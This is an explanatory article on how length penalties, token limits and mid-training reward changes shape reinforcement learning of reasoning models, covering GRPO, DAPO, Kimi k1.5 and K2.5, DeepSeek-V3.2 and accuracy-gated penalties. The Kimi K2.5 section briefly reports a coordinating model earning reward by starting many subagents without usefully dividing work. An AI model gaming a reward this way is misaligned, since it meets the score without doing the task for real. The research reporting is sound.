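# Length penalties and mid-training reward changes in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

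## How length enters the reward

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Researchers call this working a chain of thought and measure its length in tokens, the words and fragments of words that the model produces one at a time. Developers train models to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The chains of thought tend to grow longer during this training. Long answers are slow and expensive to generate, so many developers add a length penalty (a term in the score that falls as a response grows) or cap the number of tokens, often partway through training. Some models then keep nearly all their accuracy with well under half the text, while others start giving very short, wrong answers.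 Much of this difference comes from the formula used to include length in the score.

### Scoring a group of attempts

The usual training material is mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes a typical run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each training step, its model R1-Zero wrote 16 complete responses to each of 32 problems. Each response sampled in training is called a rollout, and the rollouts for a single problem form a group. Fixed rules then scored every rollout without judging the reasoning itself. They gave one reward for a correct final answer and an equally weighted one for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags.

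R1-Zero's training algorithm was GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which much of the later work on length also uses. GRPO grades on a curve. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the size of the group, and std is the standard deviation of the rewards. The advantage $A_i$ is the same for every token in the rollout. The update raises the probability of those tokens if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative, and a larger magnitude makes the update stronger. The updated model then generates the next batch of rollouts.

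Suppose a group has four rollouts. A and B are right and take 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, while C and D are wrong and take 4,000 and 10,000. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. C and D therefore get an advantage of −1, and A and B both get +1, even though B is three times as long as A.

If all four answers had been right, every reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. A group with zero advantages contributes nothing to the update, and the same happens when every answer is wrong. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, emphasizes the all-right case because such groups become more common as the model improves. Its remedy, which *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) also describes, is to keep sampling problems until the batch holds only groups with both right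 and wrong answers.

GRPO learns from differences between rollouts, so it learns little when a model's rollouts all look the same. The usual measure of this variety is entropy, which is how spread out the model's choices of next token are. Low entropy means little exploration. In DAPO's first GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly, and the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical.

### Why responses grow

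A reward for correctness alone gives a model no reason to be brief. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a right answer earns the same reward whether it took 50 tokens or 2,000. That alone would only let length drift, but longer reasoning often helps a model reach the right answer because it leaves room to check a step, notice an error and try another route. R1-Zero's responses lengthened steadily during training while its accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

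Some of the growth may have nothing to do with better reasoning. In its common form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so it divides by the response's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short right answers and long wrong ones. In the group above, D's advantage of −1 is spread over 10,000 tokens and C's over 4,000, so each token of the longer wrong answer gets a weaker push downward. Among right answers, the same division favours the shorter one. When they removed this division and the division by the standard deviation from training runs on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, responses stopped lengthening once the gains in reward had slowed, and wrong answers on the test problems became much shorter. In *RL in Name Only* (2025), a model trained on right and wrong responses wrote at greater length than one trained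 on right responses only, which supports this explanation.

The size and direction of this effect are disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the mechanism but finds its effect in GRPO small, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways of averaging on a 104-billion-parameter model. Length stayed flat when they averaged within each response and grew when they gave every token equal weight. The DAPO team reports nearly the reverse. When they averaged within each response, long samples full of gibberish and repetition were penalized too little, and length rose in an unhealthy way. Both results may be right. Equal token weights amplify whatever the long responses have in common, so length should grow where most long responses succeed and shrink where most are rambling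 failures. This is a conjecture, but it fits what each team says about its long responses.

Whatever the mix of causes, responses become longer than the problems require. Tang and colleagues tracked easy questions that their model already answered correctly on the first rollout, and the responses to those questions also kept getting longer. Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally. Spending many more tokens than a correct answer needs is called overthinking. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of elementary problems that take thousands of tokens when a few hundred would do.

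Overthinking raises the user's bill and lengthens the wait for an answer. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) adds that very long reasoning does not reliably raise accuracy across tasks. Long responses also slow training, because each step in a synchronised system waits for the slowest rollouts to finish. The technical report *Kimi k1.5* (2025), from the Chinese developer of the model of that name, says that growing responses improved performance but were costly enough in training and in use that the team decided to restrain their length.

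### A penalty, a limit or a target

Developers bring length into the reward in three ways. The most direct is to subtract something for every token. Lee and colleagues tested the reward

$$r = c - 0.3\,\frac{\ell}{L}$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\ell$ is the length of the chain of thought and $L$ is the maximum length. Other penalties are relative. Kimi k1.5's, for instance, depends on where a response falls between the shortest and the longest in its group, so that the standard moves along with the model.

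With a token limit, the training system stops each response at a fixed length, and a response that has not reached its answer by then earns nothing. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) defines the simplest version as a reward of 1 if the response is correct and no longer than $\tau$ tokens, and 0 otherwise. This has no separate length term and no weight to tune. The drawback is that sound reasoning that runs too long gets the same score as nonsense. In DAPO's experiments, leaving cut-off responses out of the update raised the AIME score from 30 to 36. DAPO later added a penalty before the limit, which starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point.

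A target length in the reward encourages responses of a certain length without truncating them there. Liu, Zhou and colleagues allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens and added a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers under a target such as 4,096 tokens. Correct answers over the target got no bonus but kept their reward for being correct. The target can also be given in the prompt, which lets the user choose the length after training.

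The table gives the advantage of each rollout in the group of four under five rewards, to show how much the choice of reward matters. Both penalties have a weight of 0.3 and a maximum length of 10,000 tokens. The limit and the target are both 5,000 tokens, and the target has the bonus of 0.5.

| Rollout | Correctness only | Penalty on right answers | Penalty on all answers | Token limit | Target length |
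|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, 2,000 tokens | +1.00 | +1.10 | +1.10 | +1.73 | +1.35 |
| B: right, 6,000 tokens | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.88 | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| C: wrong, 4,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.83 | −0.58 | −0.96 |
| D: wrong, 10,000 tokens | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.58 | −0.96 |

The limit makes training discourage rollout B, a correct solution, exactly as much as the two failures. B still counts as a success under the other four rewards, though a smaller one than A under all but the first.

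The columns also differ in how they treat C and D. A correct-only penalty applies only to right answers, while a penalty on all answers makes a short wrong answer score higher than a long one. Lee and colleagues weight length by $\alpha$ on right answers and $\beta$ on wrong ones, so a correct-only penalty has $\beta = 0$. The target-length bonus above is also correct-only. The hard limit doesn't distinguish among wrong answers either, since they earn zero at any length.

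Penalising long wrong answers makes some sense, because they waste as much computing time as long correct ones and because GRPO, according to Liu, Chen and colleagues, already encourages them. But a wrong answer is often a sign that the problem needed more work, so Liu, Zhou and colleagues offer a variant of their method that encourages further exploration on wrong answers.

When the reward depends only on correctness, every answer in an all-wrong group gets an advantage of zero. If the length penalty also covers wrong answers, and four of them run to 4,000, 4,100, 4,200 and 4,300 tokens, their rewards differ only in the third decimal place. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is equally tiny, so the advantages come out at +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The shortest wrong answer now gets a bigger push than a right answer got in the original group, though it is only 100 tokens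 shorter than the next. Lee and colleagues trace much of collapse, a lasting fall in both response length and accuracy, to penalties of this kind. Penalizing only correct answers keeps the advantages in all-wrong groups at zero, but GRPO can still magnify small length differences in a group where every answer is right.

### Changing the reward during a run

Developers can change a penalty's weight, a length limit or a length target during training. They may add length pressure to a run that had none. They may also warm up a penalty, training first without it or with a weak version and applying it in full later. Kimi k1.5's developers used no penalty at first and a constant one afterwards, because in early experiments the penalty could slow the initial phase of training. Tightening means lowering a limit or a target, or raising a weight. Liu, Zhou and colleagues automated the adjustment by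 periodically re-estimating separate targets for easy, medium and hard problems, for example every 20 training steps.

Other runs raise the length limit during training. R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 afterward, and both its accuracy and its response length jumped at the change. Tang and colleagues started at 4,000 tokens and doubled the limit every 800 steps until it reached 64,000.

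When the reward changes during training, the model still behaves as it learned to under the old reward, so its next rollouts will look like its last. GRPO can only shift probability among responses that the model samples. Liu, Chen and colleagues state that in the limiting case, where a model never samples a response that reaches the correct answer, reinforcement learning has no reward signal to improve it with. Similarly, a model that always checks its result three times cannot receive a bonus for checking once until some rollout checks only once.

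Rare behaviour is also slow to spread. GRPO limits how far one update pushes a token's probability, and DAPO notes that at the usual setting, the push on a token with a probability of 1% stops at 1.2%. At that rate, the token would need at least 22 updates in a row to reach 50%. If a long first phase has also lowered entropy, short answers may be even rarer when the penalty is introduced, which is a reason not to wait too long. However, a model that has trained longer gets more answers right, and only correct answers can be rewarded for being short without the hazards of rewarding short failures.

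With a hard limit the problem becomes easy to count. Liu, Zhou and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 family and retrained it under limits well below its original 32,768 tokens. On MATH500, a set of moderately hard problems, only 15% of its responses had exceeded 8,192 tokens. On AIME more than 75% had. Over 45% of the training rollouts hit the limit at first, and more than 10% still did after 200 steps. The results followed the same line:

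| Token limit in training | Average accuracy, four benchmarks | Average tokens | Accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None below the original | 56.9% | 10,177 | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 | 55.3% | 2,915 | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 | 52.3% | 2,009 | 80.9% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 | 49.4% | 1,646 | 77.7% | 19.2% |

With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the model's responses were 71% shorter and its average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, which is a very good tradeoff. At 4,096 tokens, it lost a third of its AIME score. Tang and colleagues saw a similar sharp drop at the tightest limit in a trillion-parameter model, which they trained with separate limits for three reasoning modes. Averaged over their tests, the high mode used 20,817 tokens per response, the medium mode used 8,085, and the low mode, which had a limit of 4,000, used 2,353. On AIME 2026, the three modes scored 91.4%, 90.8%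 and 68.8%.

As a length limit drops, more groups of rollouts earn no reward and so provide no training signal. For a rough estimate, suppose a model answers 28.9% of its rollouts correctly, as the small model did on AIME, and that length and correctness are unrelated. Without a limit, about 0.4% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no right answer. If a quarter of the responses fit under the limit, about 7% of rollouts earn a reward and 30% of groups earn none. If only one response in fifty fits, 0.6% of rollouts earn a reward and 91% of groups earn none. Right answers are often shorter than wrong ones, so the true figures would probably be less severe, but the share of groups without a reward would still rise as the limit drops. Every response in such a group has zero advantage, so the group doesn't push the model towards shorter answers or anything else. Filtering these groups out, as DAPO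 does, keeps the batch full, but with problems the model can already solve briefly, and the hard ones drop out of training.

Adding a length penalty or bonus to the correctness reward avoids this, because long correct answers still receive some reward. The added term shifts the model towards the shorter responses it already produces. As the typical response gets shorter, even shorter ones appear among the rollouts, and the reward can then favour those. Lowering a length limit in steps can use the same process, if each new limit cuts off some responses but leaves enough room for many correct answers.

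## Kimi k1.5: a penalty switched on after an initial phase

The developers of Kimi k1.5 published both the formula of their length penalty and the order in which they applied it. *Kimi k1.5* calculates a response's position within its group as follows:

$$\lambda_i = 0.5 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$. A right answer gets $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. A wrong answer gets $\lambda_i$ or zero, whichever is lower, so it can be penalized for being long but never gets a positive length reward. If all the responses have the same length, they all get a length reward of zero. The team multiplied the length reward by an unpublished weight and added the result to the correctness reward of 1 or 0.

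For four responses of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens, the range is 4,000 tokens and the length rewards before weighting are:

| Length in tokens | If the answer is right | If the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Right and wrong answers share one length scale, so a single very long wrong answer can weaken the length penalty on right answers. If the longest response were a wrong answer of 20,000 tokens instead of 5,000, right answers of 2,000 and 3,000 tokens would earn 0.45 and 0.39, almost as much as the shortest response.

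The zero ceiling for wrong answers weakens the incentive to fail quickly. In an all-wrong group with the lengths in the table, the three shorter responses get the same reward, so training does not favor 1,000 tokens over 3,000. Their reward is slightly above the group's average because the longest response lowers it. This advantage stays small because Kimi's algorithm subtracts the group's mean but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. With an illustrative weight of 0.2, each of the three gets an advantage of +0.025, compared with +0.5 for a right answer in a half-right group without a length penalty.

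### Pressure that does not fade

A drawback of dividing by the group's range is that it penalizes small differences in length as much as large ones. Suppose the model has become consistent and its four responses now take 3,000, 3,010, 3,020 and 3,040 tokens. If all are right, their length rewards are again 0.5, 0.25, 0 and −0.5. The rewards for the shortest and longest would differ by 1 whether their lengths differed by 40 tokens or 4,000. A penalty proportional to length would barely distinguish these responses before normalization.

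The penalty therefore has no built-in length at which it stops. The loss of reward when short answers start to be wrong limits the shortening, and the weight determines how much accuracy can be lost before that happens. Suppose the weight is again 0.2 and the model can solve a problem in a long way or a short way, which are the longest and shortest in the group. The long way earns 0.9 when right and −0.1 when wrong, while the short way earns 1.1 when right and 0 when wrong. If the long way is right 90% of the time, it earns 0.80 on average, and the short way matches that with an accuracy of only 73%. Training would thus favour the short way even if it lowered accuracy by up to 17 points, whether it saved thousands of tokens or a few dozen.

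### The delayed start

By the same arithmetic, an early penalty could do harm. Near the start of training, the long way might be right only 30% of the time. Its average reward would then be 0.20, and the short way would need an accuracy of only 18% to match it. The model could therefore give up two in five of its right answers for brevity, compared with one in five when the long way was right 90% of the time.

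Kimi's team delayed the length penalty because it had slowed early training in their first experiments. The change from no penalty to a constant one happens in a single step, though the team calls it a gradual warm-up. They do not say when they made the switch. They also give no results from a run with the penalty on from the start, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Other methods tie the start of the penalty to measured accuracy.

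The team's experiments with a smaller internal model indirectly support the delay. Over about 150 training iterations, accuracy and response length rose together, and length rose faster on harder benchmarks. In linear fits, accuracy rises by 3.4 points for every extra 1,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and by 1.4 points on the easier MATH500. These slopes overstate the effect of length alone, because a model later in training has also learned other things. Still, they fit the idea that a length penalty would do the most harm where the model is still learning to solve hard problems.

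The team's views on exploration also support delaying the penalty. The team left out the usual component that estimates how promising each partial solution is, because it would discourage wrong turns, and they wanted the model to learn from making mistakes and recovering. A length penalty discourages wrong turns too, because they make responses longer. Starting it later gives the model time to learn to recover before wrong turns reduce its reward.

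### A separate phase for short answers

The delayed penalty restrained growth in response length during the main run. To get a model that answers briefly, the team added another phase of reinforcement learning, called long2short. It chose the model from the main run that best balanced performance and token use, then continued training with the same length penalty and a much lower maximum response length. During the main run, the system could save an unfinished response and continue it in the next iteration, up to a context of 128,000 tokens. The lower maximum in long2short penalized responses that ran too long, even if they might have been correct.

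The team compared this phase with three cheaper ways to shorten responses:

- averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one, with no further training
- sampling eight responses to each question and fine-tuning the model on the shortest correct one
- training on pairs with DPO (direct preference optimization), where the shortest correct response is preferred to longer ones, including correct responses 1.5 times as long

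Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the tokens used. The resulting model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, with 3,272 tokens per response. DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2%, the highest among the conventional models in the team's comparison, which do not reason at length. The model evidently kept much of what it had learned while writing long responses after its responses were shortened. However, the team did not train a comparable model under the low maximum length from the beginning, so the results do not show how much the order of the phases contributed.

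On MATH500, the shortest model from the long2short phase scored 88.2%, while the team's main short model scored 94.6%. Shortening the responses further eventually lost correct answers even on moderately hard problems. This comparison is a better indication of the lost accuracy than one with Kimi k1.5's headline score of 77.5% on AIME. That score is probably the wrong baseline, because the chart comparing the short models includes the long model they started from, and the chart's accuracy scale only goes up to about 60%.

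### Alternating budgets in Kimi K2.5

The k1.5 team suggested repeating the cycle of long training and shortening. A year later, *Kimi K2.5* (2026) described a method that does something similar within a single run. The method addresses a problem the team calls length-overfitting. Models trained under rigid token budgets often kept cutting their reasoning short on complex problems even when given more tokens, so a larger budget did not recover the lost accuracy.

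The method, Toggle, alternates between two rewards every fixed number of training iterations. In the unrestricted phase, the model earns the ordinary reward $r$ for any response within the maximum length. In the budget phase, the reward is

$$\tilde r_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if } a < a^* \text{ or } \ell_i \le b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the model's mean accuracy on the problem, $a^*$ is a threshold and $b$ is the problem's token budget. If the model often gets a problem right, a correct response must fit the budget to earn anything. If it usually gets the problem wrong, the budget does not apply.

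The team sets the budget at a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's own correct responses at the beginning of training, then keeps it fixed. This avoids a problem with tight uniform limits, under which whole groups may earn no reward. Suppose the model solves a problem in 12 of 16 rollouts and the budget is the median length of the correct ones. About six correct rollouts then fit, so the group still contains successes to learn from. A fixed budget also removes the constant pressure to shorten responses in k1.5's formula, because a response that already fits gains nothing by getting shorter.

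The accuracy condition guards against short, wrong answers. If the model starts giving them on a problem, its accuracy falls below the threshold and the budget for that problem no longer applies, even in the middle of a budget phase. Correct answers count toward accuracy even when they exceed the budget, so the budget still applies to a model whose answers are correct but too long.

The team tested Toggle on Kimi K2 Thinking, an existing reasoning model. It shortened output by 25–30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much less common, which suggests that much of the removed text was redundant. A version trained only on mathematics and programming also produced shorter output on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which test science and general knowledge, with only a small loss of accuracy.

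These results show that Toggle as a whole works on a strong model, but not how much the alternation contributes, because they compare the model before and after Toggle rather than alternating and continuous budgets. The team also does not report the accuracy threshold, the percentile or the length of each phase, which another developer would need to reproduce the result.

Kimi K2.5 also changes its rewards during training, but it phases them out instead of introducing them later. The team trained a coordinating model to split work among subagents, which are other copies of a model that handle parts of a task. Early on, the coordinator earned extra reward for starting subagents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. It could earn this reward by starting many subagents without dividing the work usefully, so the team also rewarded completed subtasks. Both extra rewards shrank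 to zero during training. It makes sense to offer the reward for starting subagents early and then remove it, because it encourages the model to try more things, whereas a length penalty narrows what the model tries and is better suited to starting later.

### Other schedules in 2026

*Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) proposes training for accuracy, then for compression, then for accuracy again. Compression applies only to problems that the model has mastered and for which it has already produced a more concise rollout. Responses became 20–40% shorter, with comparable or higher accuracy. As with Toggle, the effect extended beyond the training material. A model trained on mathematics also wrote less when programming, following instructions and answering general-knowledge questions.

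Length can also rise and fall under a penalty without such clearly separated phases. Meta trained Muse Spark, a model it released in 2026, to maximize correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On AIME and some other tests, the model first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then led it to solve problems with far fewer tokens, which Meta calls thought compression. After that, its reasoning grew longer again.

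A constant penalty could produce the first turn by itself. While a group contains both right and wrong answers, correctness accounts for most of the difference in reward. Once nearly all the answers are right, most of the difference comes from length, so the penalty has more influence on what the model learns. This is only a possible explanation for Muse Spark, since raising the penalty's weight partway through training would look much the same to an outside observer. If it is right, a constant penalty may provide some of the benefit of a delayed start on problems that the model learns quickly.

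### A weaker penalty in DeepSeek-V3.2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) provides rare evidence about the drawbacks of a length penalty in a large production model. DeepSeek trained the official V3.2 with a length penalty and rewards for correct results and for keeping to one language. It also trained an experimental variant, V3.2-Speciale, with a reduced length penalty. Because these were separate models, the comparison concerns the strength of the penalty, not its timing.

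| Benchmark | V3.2 accuracy | V3.2 tokens | Speciale accuracy | Speciale tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1% | 16,000 | 96.0% | 23,000 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 92.5% | 19,000 | 99.2% | 27,000 |
| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.3% | 27,000 | 84.5% | 45,000 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3% | 16,000 | 88.7% | 27,000 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 82.4% | 7,000 | 85.7% | 16,000 |
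| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.1% | 21,000 | 30.6% | 35,000 |

Speciale was more accurate on every test and used about 40% to 130% more tokens. The benefit of the extra tokens varied widely. On HMMT, using 8,000 more tokens cut wrong answers from 7.5% to 0.8%. On GPQA Diamond, using more than twice as many tokens raised the score by 3.3 points.

Speciale's gains cannot all be attributed to the weaker penalty, because DeepSeek also trained the model only on reasoning data and added data and a reward method from its earlier work on mathematical proofs. DeepSeek also describes the penalty inconsistently, referring in one place to a reduced penalty and in another to removing the restriction. Assuming that the other changes helped Speciale, the differences in the table are best read as a rough upper estimate of how much the stricter penalty reduced V3.2's performance.

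DeepSeek deliberately accepted this trade-off, imposing stricter token limits on the official V3.2 model to make it cheaper and faster to run. Its release note recommended V3.2 for daily use and offered Speciale only through the API (DeepSeek, 2025). Higher scores did not always require longer reasoning. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 91.9% on GPQA Diamond with 8,000 tokens, half as many as Speciale used.

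Even the stricter penalty did not eliminate overthinking. In tests where V3.2 had to use software tools, it often checked its work redundantly, and some attempts exceeded its 128,000-token context limit. This lowered its scores, particularly on tasks involving GitHub and web browsers.

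## Penalties that wait until the model is accurate

Kimi k1.5's developers chose when to turn on their length penalty and then left it on. A penalty can instead depend on the model's measured accuracy, turning on when accuracy is high and off when it drops. Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe one such rule, the lazy length penalty, in *Shorten After You're Right*, which they first released in 2025.

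Yuan and colleagues first ran the experiment missing from Kimi's report, applying Kimi's formula from the first step of training on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short, accuracy became unstable and solutions became less varied. These runs used the REINFORCE++ algorithm, so this kind of collapse is not limited to GRPO. Yuan and colleagues offer two explanations. Kimi's formula can penalize wrong answers, which discourages exploration, and a model may need long responses to discover a working method.

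### Three conditions

The lazy penalty adds the following length reward to the ordinary reward:

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the answer is wrong or } a < a_{\max} - \tau_a \\ 0.5 & \text{if the answer is right and } \ell_i \le \ell_{\min} + \tau_\ell \\ 0.5 - \dfrac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}} & \text{for longer right answers} \end{cases}$$

Here $a$ is the fraction of correct answers in the current batch, and $a_{\max}$ is its highest value so far. $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest correct answers to the same problem. A response therefore loses reward for length only if it is correct, the batch's accuracy is within $\tau_a$ of the best so far, and the response is more than $\tau_\ell$ tokens longer than the shortest correct answer.

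In the logic runs, each batch had eight puzzles with eight responses each, $\tau_a$ was 5 percentage points and $\tau_\ell$ was 200 tokens. Suppose the best batch so far had 52 right answers out of 64, or 81.25%. The penalty then applies to any batch with at least 49 right answers. If the current batch has 50, one of its puzzles might be scored like this:

| Response | Lazy length reward | Kimi k1.5's length reward |
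|---|---|---|
| Right, 600 tokens | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Right, 750 tokens | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Right, 900 tokens | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Right, 1,100 tokens | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Right, 1,600 tokens | −0.50 | −0.07 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 1,300 tokens | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 2,500 tokens | 0.00 | −0.50 |

If only 48 answers in the batch were right, every value in the middle column would be zero. When the penalty is on, though, it is larger than Kimi's for the longest right answer here, because the 2,500-token failure no longer widens the length scale.

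The tolerance band gives the penalty a stopping point, which Kimi's formula lacks. Once all the right answers to a problem are within 200 tokens of the shortest, they earn the same reward. The reward drops abruptly at the edge of the band, however. If a puzzle has right answers of 600 and 800 tokens, both earn 0.5, but if the second has 810 tokens, it earns −0.5.

Yuan and colleagues say the accuracy condition delays the penalty until training is stable, but the formula sets no minimum accuracy. A model whose accuracy rises steadily from 10% to 15% meets the condition throughout. In practice, the penalty was often off early in training because batch accuracy was still dropping well below its previous best.

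The condition matters at least as much later in training, when it can stop the length reward from lowering accuracy further. In the mathematics runs, a right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one in the correct format lost half a point. As with Kimi's penalty, the reward alone could favour a short method over a more accurate long one. If the long method is right 90% of the time, a short one that is right only 68% of the time earns the same average reward. But once batch accuracy falls more than 5 percentage points below its best, the length reward disappears and only correctness counts.

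### Results in four settings

Yuan and colleagues added the penalty to four existing training recipes. Logic-RL trains on puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth, and the team tested it on puzzles with two to eight people. DeepScaleR, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Reason train on mathematics. DeepScaleR starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, while the other three start from Qwen2.5-7B, a general Alibaba model. For mathematics, the length tolerance was 50 or 100 tokens, and the accuracy tolerance was 5 points, or 2 for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

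Each cell in the table gives average accuracy, then average tokens per response over the whole of training, then average tokens at the end.

| Recipe | No length penalty | Kimi's penalty in a second stage | Lazy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | 79% / 1,477 / 2,632 | 82% / 1,477 / 763 | 93% / 889 / 535 |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2% / 2,523 / 3,072 | 46.8% / 2,523 / 1,678 | 48.0% / 1,692 / 1,700 |
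| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% / 746 / 840 | 43.3% / 746 / 621 | 42.9% / 660 / 670 |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2% / 703 / 791 | 42.8% / 703 / 601 | 43.9% / 554 / 620 |

On logic, responses were 40% shorter over the course of training and 80% shorter at the end, and accuracy rose by 14 points. The often-quoted 33% reduction on mathematics comes from DeepScaleR alone. The other two mathematics recipes shortened responses by 11% and 21%.

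The 14-point gain probably overstates how much brevity improves reasoning. The logic runs had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and without a penalty the average response grew to 2,632, so some responses were probably cut off before reaching an answer. The unpenalized model also did worse on two-person puzzles (82%) than on four-person ones (88%), which difficulty cannot explain. In the mathematics runs, where the average response was much further below the limit, accuracy hardly changed. SimpleRL-Reason's gain of 1.7 points comes mostly from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

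For mathematics, the simpler two-stage schedule of training first and penalizing length later produced final models with responses about as short and accurate as those from the lazy penalty. But the lazy penalty saved tokens during training, while the first stage of the two-stage schedule saves none. The table understates this difference because its training figure for the two-stage schedule leaves out the second stage.

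Two other length rewards saved more tokens in most settings but lost accuracy. One, which scales down the reward for long correct answers throughout training, cut DeepScaleR's accuracy to 35.5% and Logic-RL's to 68%. With ThinkPrune, which penalizes correct answers beyond a length limit, the accuracies were 45.8% and 76%, respectively.

### Whether the timing matters

Yuan and colleagues added the three conditions one at a time in Logic-RL to separate their effects, and tracked accuracy on five-person puzzles. Restricting the penalty to correct answers was enough to avoid the worst of the collapse. Adding either the tolerance band or the accuracy condition made training more stable, and using all three gave the highest accuracy.

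A second test isolates the timing more directly. The team kept the other two conditions in place and set the accuracy tolerance to 0, 5, 10 or 100 points, where 100 leaves the penalty on permanently. Looser tolerances gave shorter responses but could lower accuracy, and 5 points worked well. Timing therefore seems to help even when the penalty ignores wrong answers and small differences in length. The team published these results only as charts, without exact numbers. They also never tried the accuracy condition without the restriction to right answers, so it is unclear whether good timing alone could fix Kimi's formula. Repeated runs would also help, because when Lee and colleagues trained twice with the same correct-only penalty, only one run collapsed.

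Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When to Continue Thinking*, provide figures for a related rule, which checks accuracy separately for each problem. The penalty is zero if the share of right answers in the group is below a threshold. Above the threshold it grows with accuracy, up to half a point for a response at least 2,048 tokens longer than the shortest right answer. The team trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model with five thresholds, using prompts which stated that the thinking was already finished, so that the model had to resume reasoning by itself when a problem needed it. These are the averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with AIME 2024 shown separately:

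| Accuracy threshold | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59.9% | 3,425 | 39.7% | 5,894 |
| 25% | 60.4% | 3,484 | 40.6% | 5,990 |
| 50% | 60.4% | 3,639 | 38.5% | 6,311 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 4,120 | 44.1% | 7,960 |
| 100% | 63.0% | 4,197 | 43.3% | 7,148 |

Raising the threshold from 0% to 100% increased accuracy by about 3 points and token use by 23%. Most of the accuracy gain came between the 50% and 75% thresholds. Ordinary GRPO without a length penalty or the special prompt reached 64.0% accuracy with 5,918 tokens, so the 100% threshold shortened responses by 29% and lowered accuracy by about one point. The benefit of waiting may be larger than it appears in the table, because even with a threshold of 0% the penalty is weaker on problems that the model often gets wrong.

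Under GRPO with a 100% accuracy threshold, groups with both right and wrong answers train the model only for correctness, and only groups where every answer is right train it for brevity. The two goals therefore never compete within a group, although a habit of writing shorter answers learned on easy problems can still spread to hard ones.

### Ranking problems by accuracy

Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, use a relative rule, GRPO-λ. They rank the problems in each batch by the share of right answers and apply a length penalty only to the top 20%. With 128 problems in a batch and 16 responses to each, that is about 26 problems. Right answers to those problems earn

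$$r_i = 1 - 0.2\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \text{mean}(\ell_{\text{right}})}{\text{std}(\ell_{\text{right}})}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A right answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is a standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85. Wrong answers earn zero. For the remaining 80% of problems, right answers earn 1 regardless of length.

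Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, which could already reason well, on problems it had solved in two to six of eight attempts. Accuracy began to fall after about 40 steps with a length penalty on every group, but was still stable after 100 steps with GRPO-λ. They argue that penalizing every group shortens reasoning faster than the model can learn to reason concisely, so the model drops useful lines of thought before finding shorter replacements. They also found that training problems that were too easy made response length collapse quickly, and that penalizing too large a share of each batch made accuracy hard to maintain.

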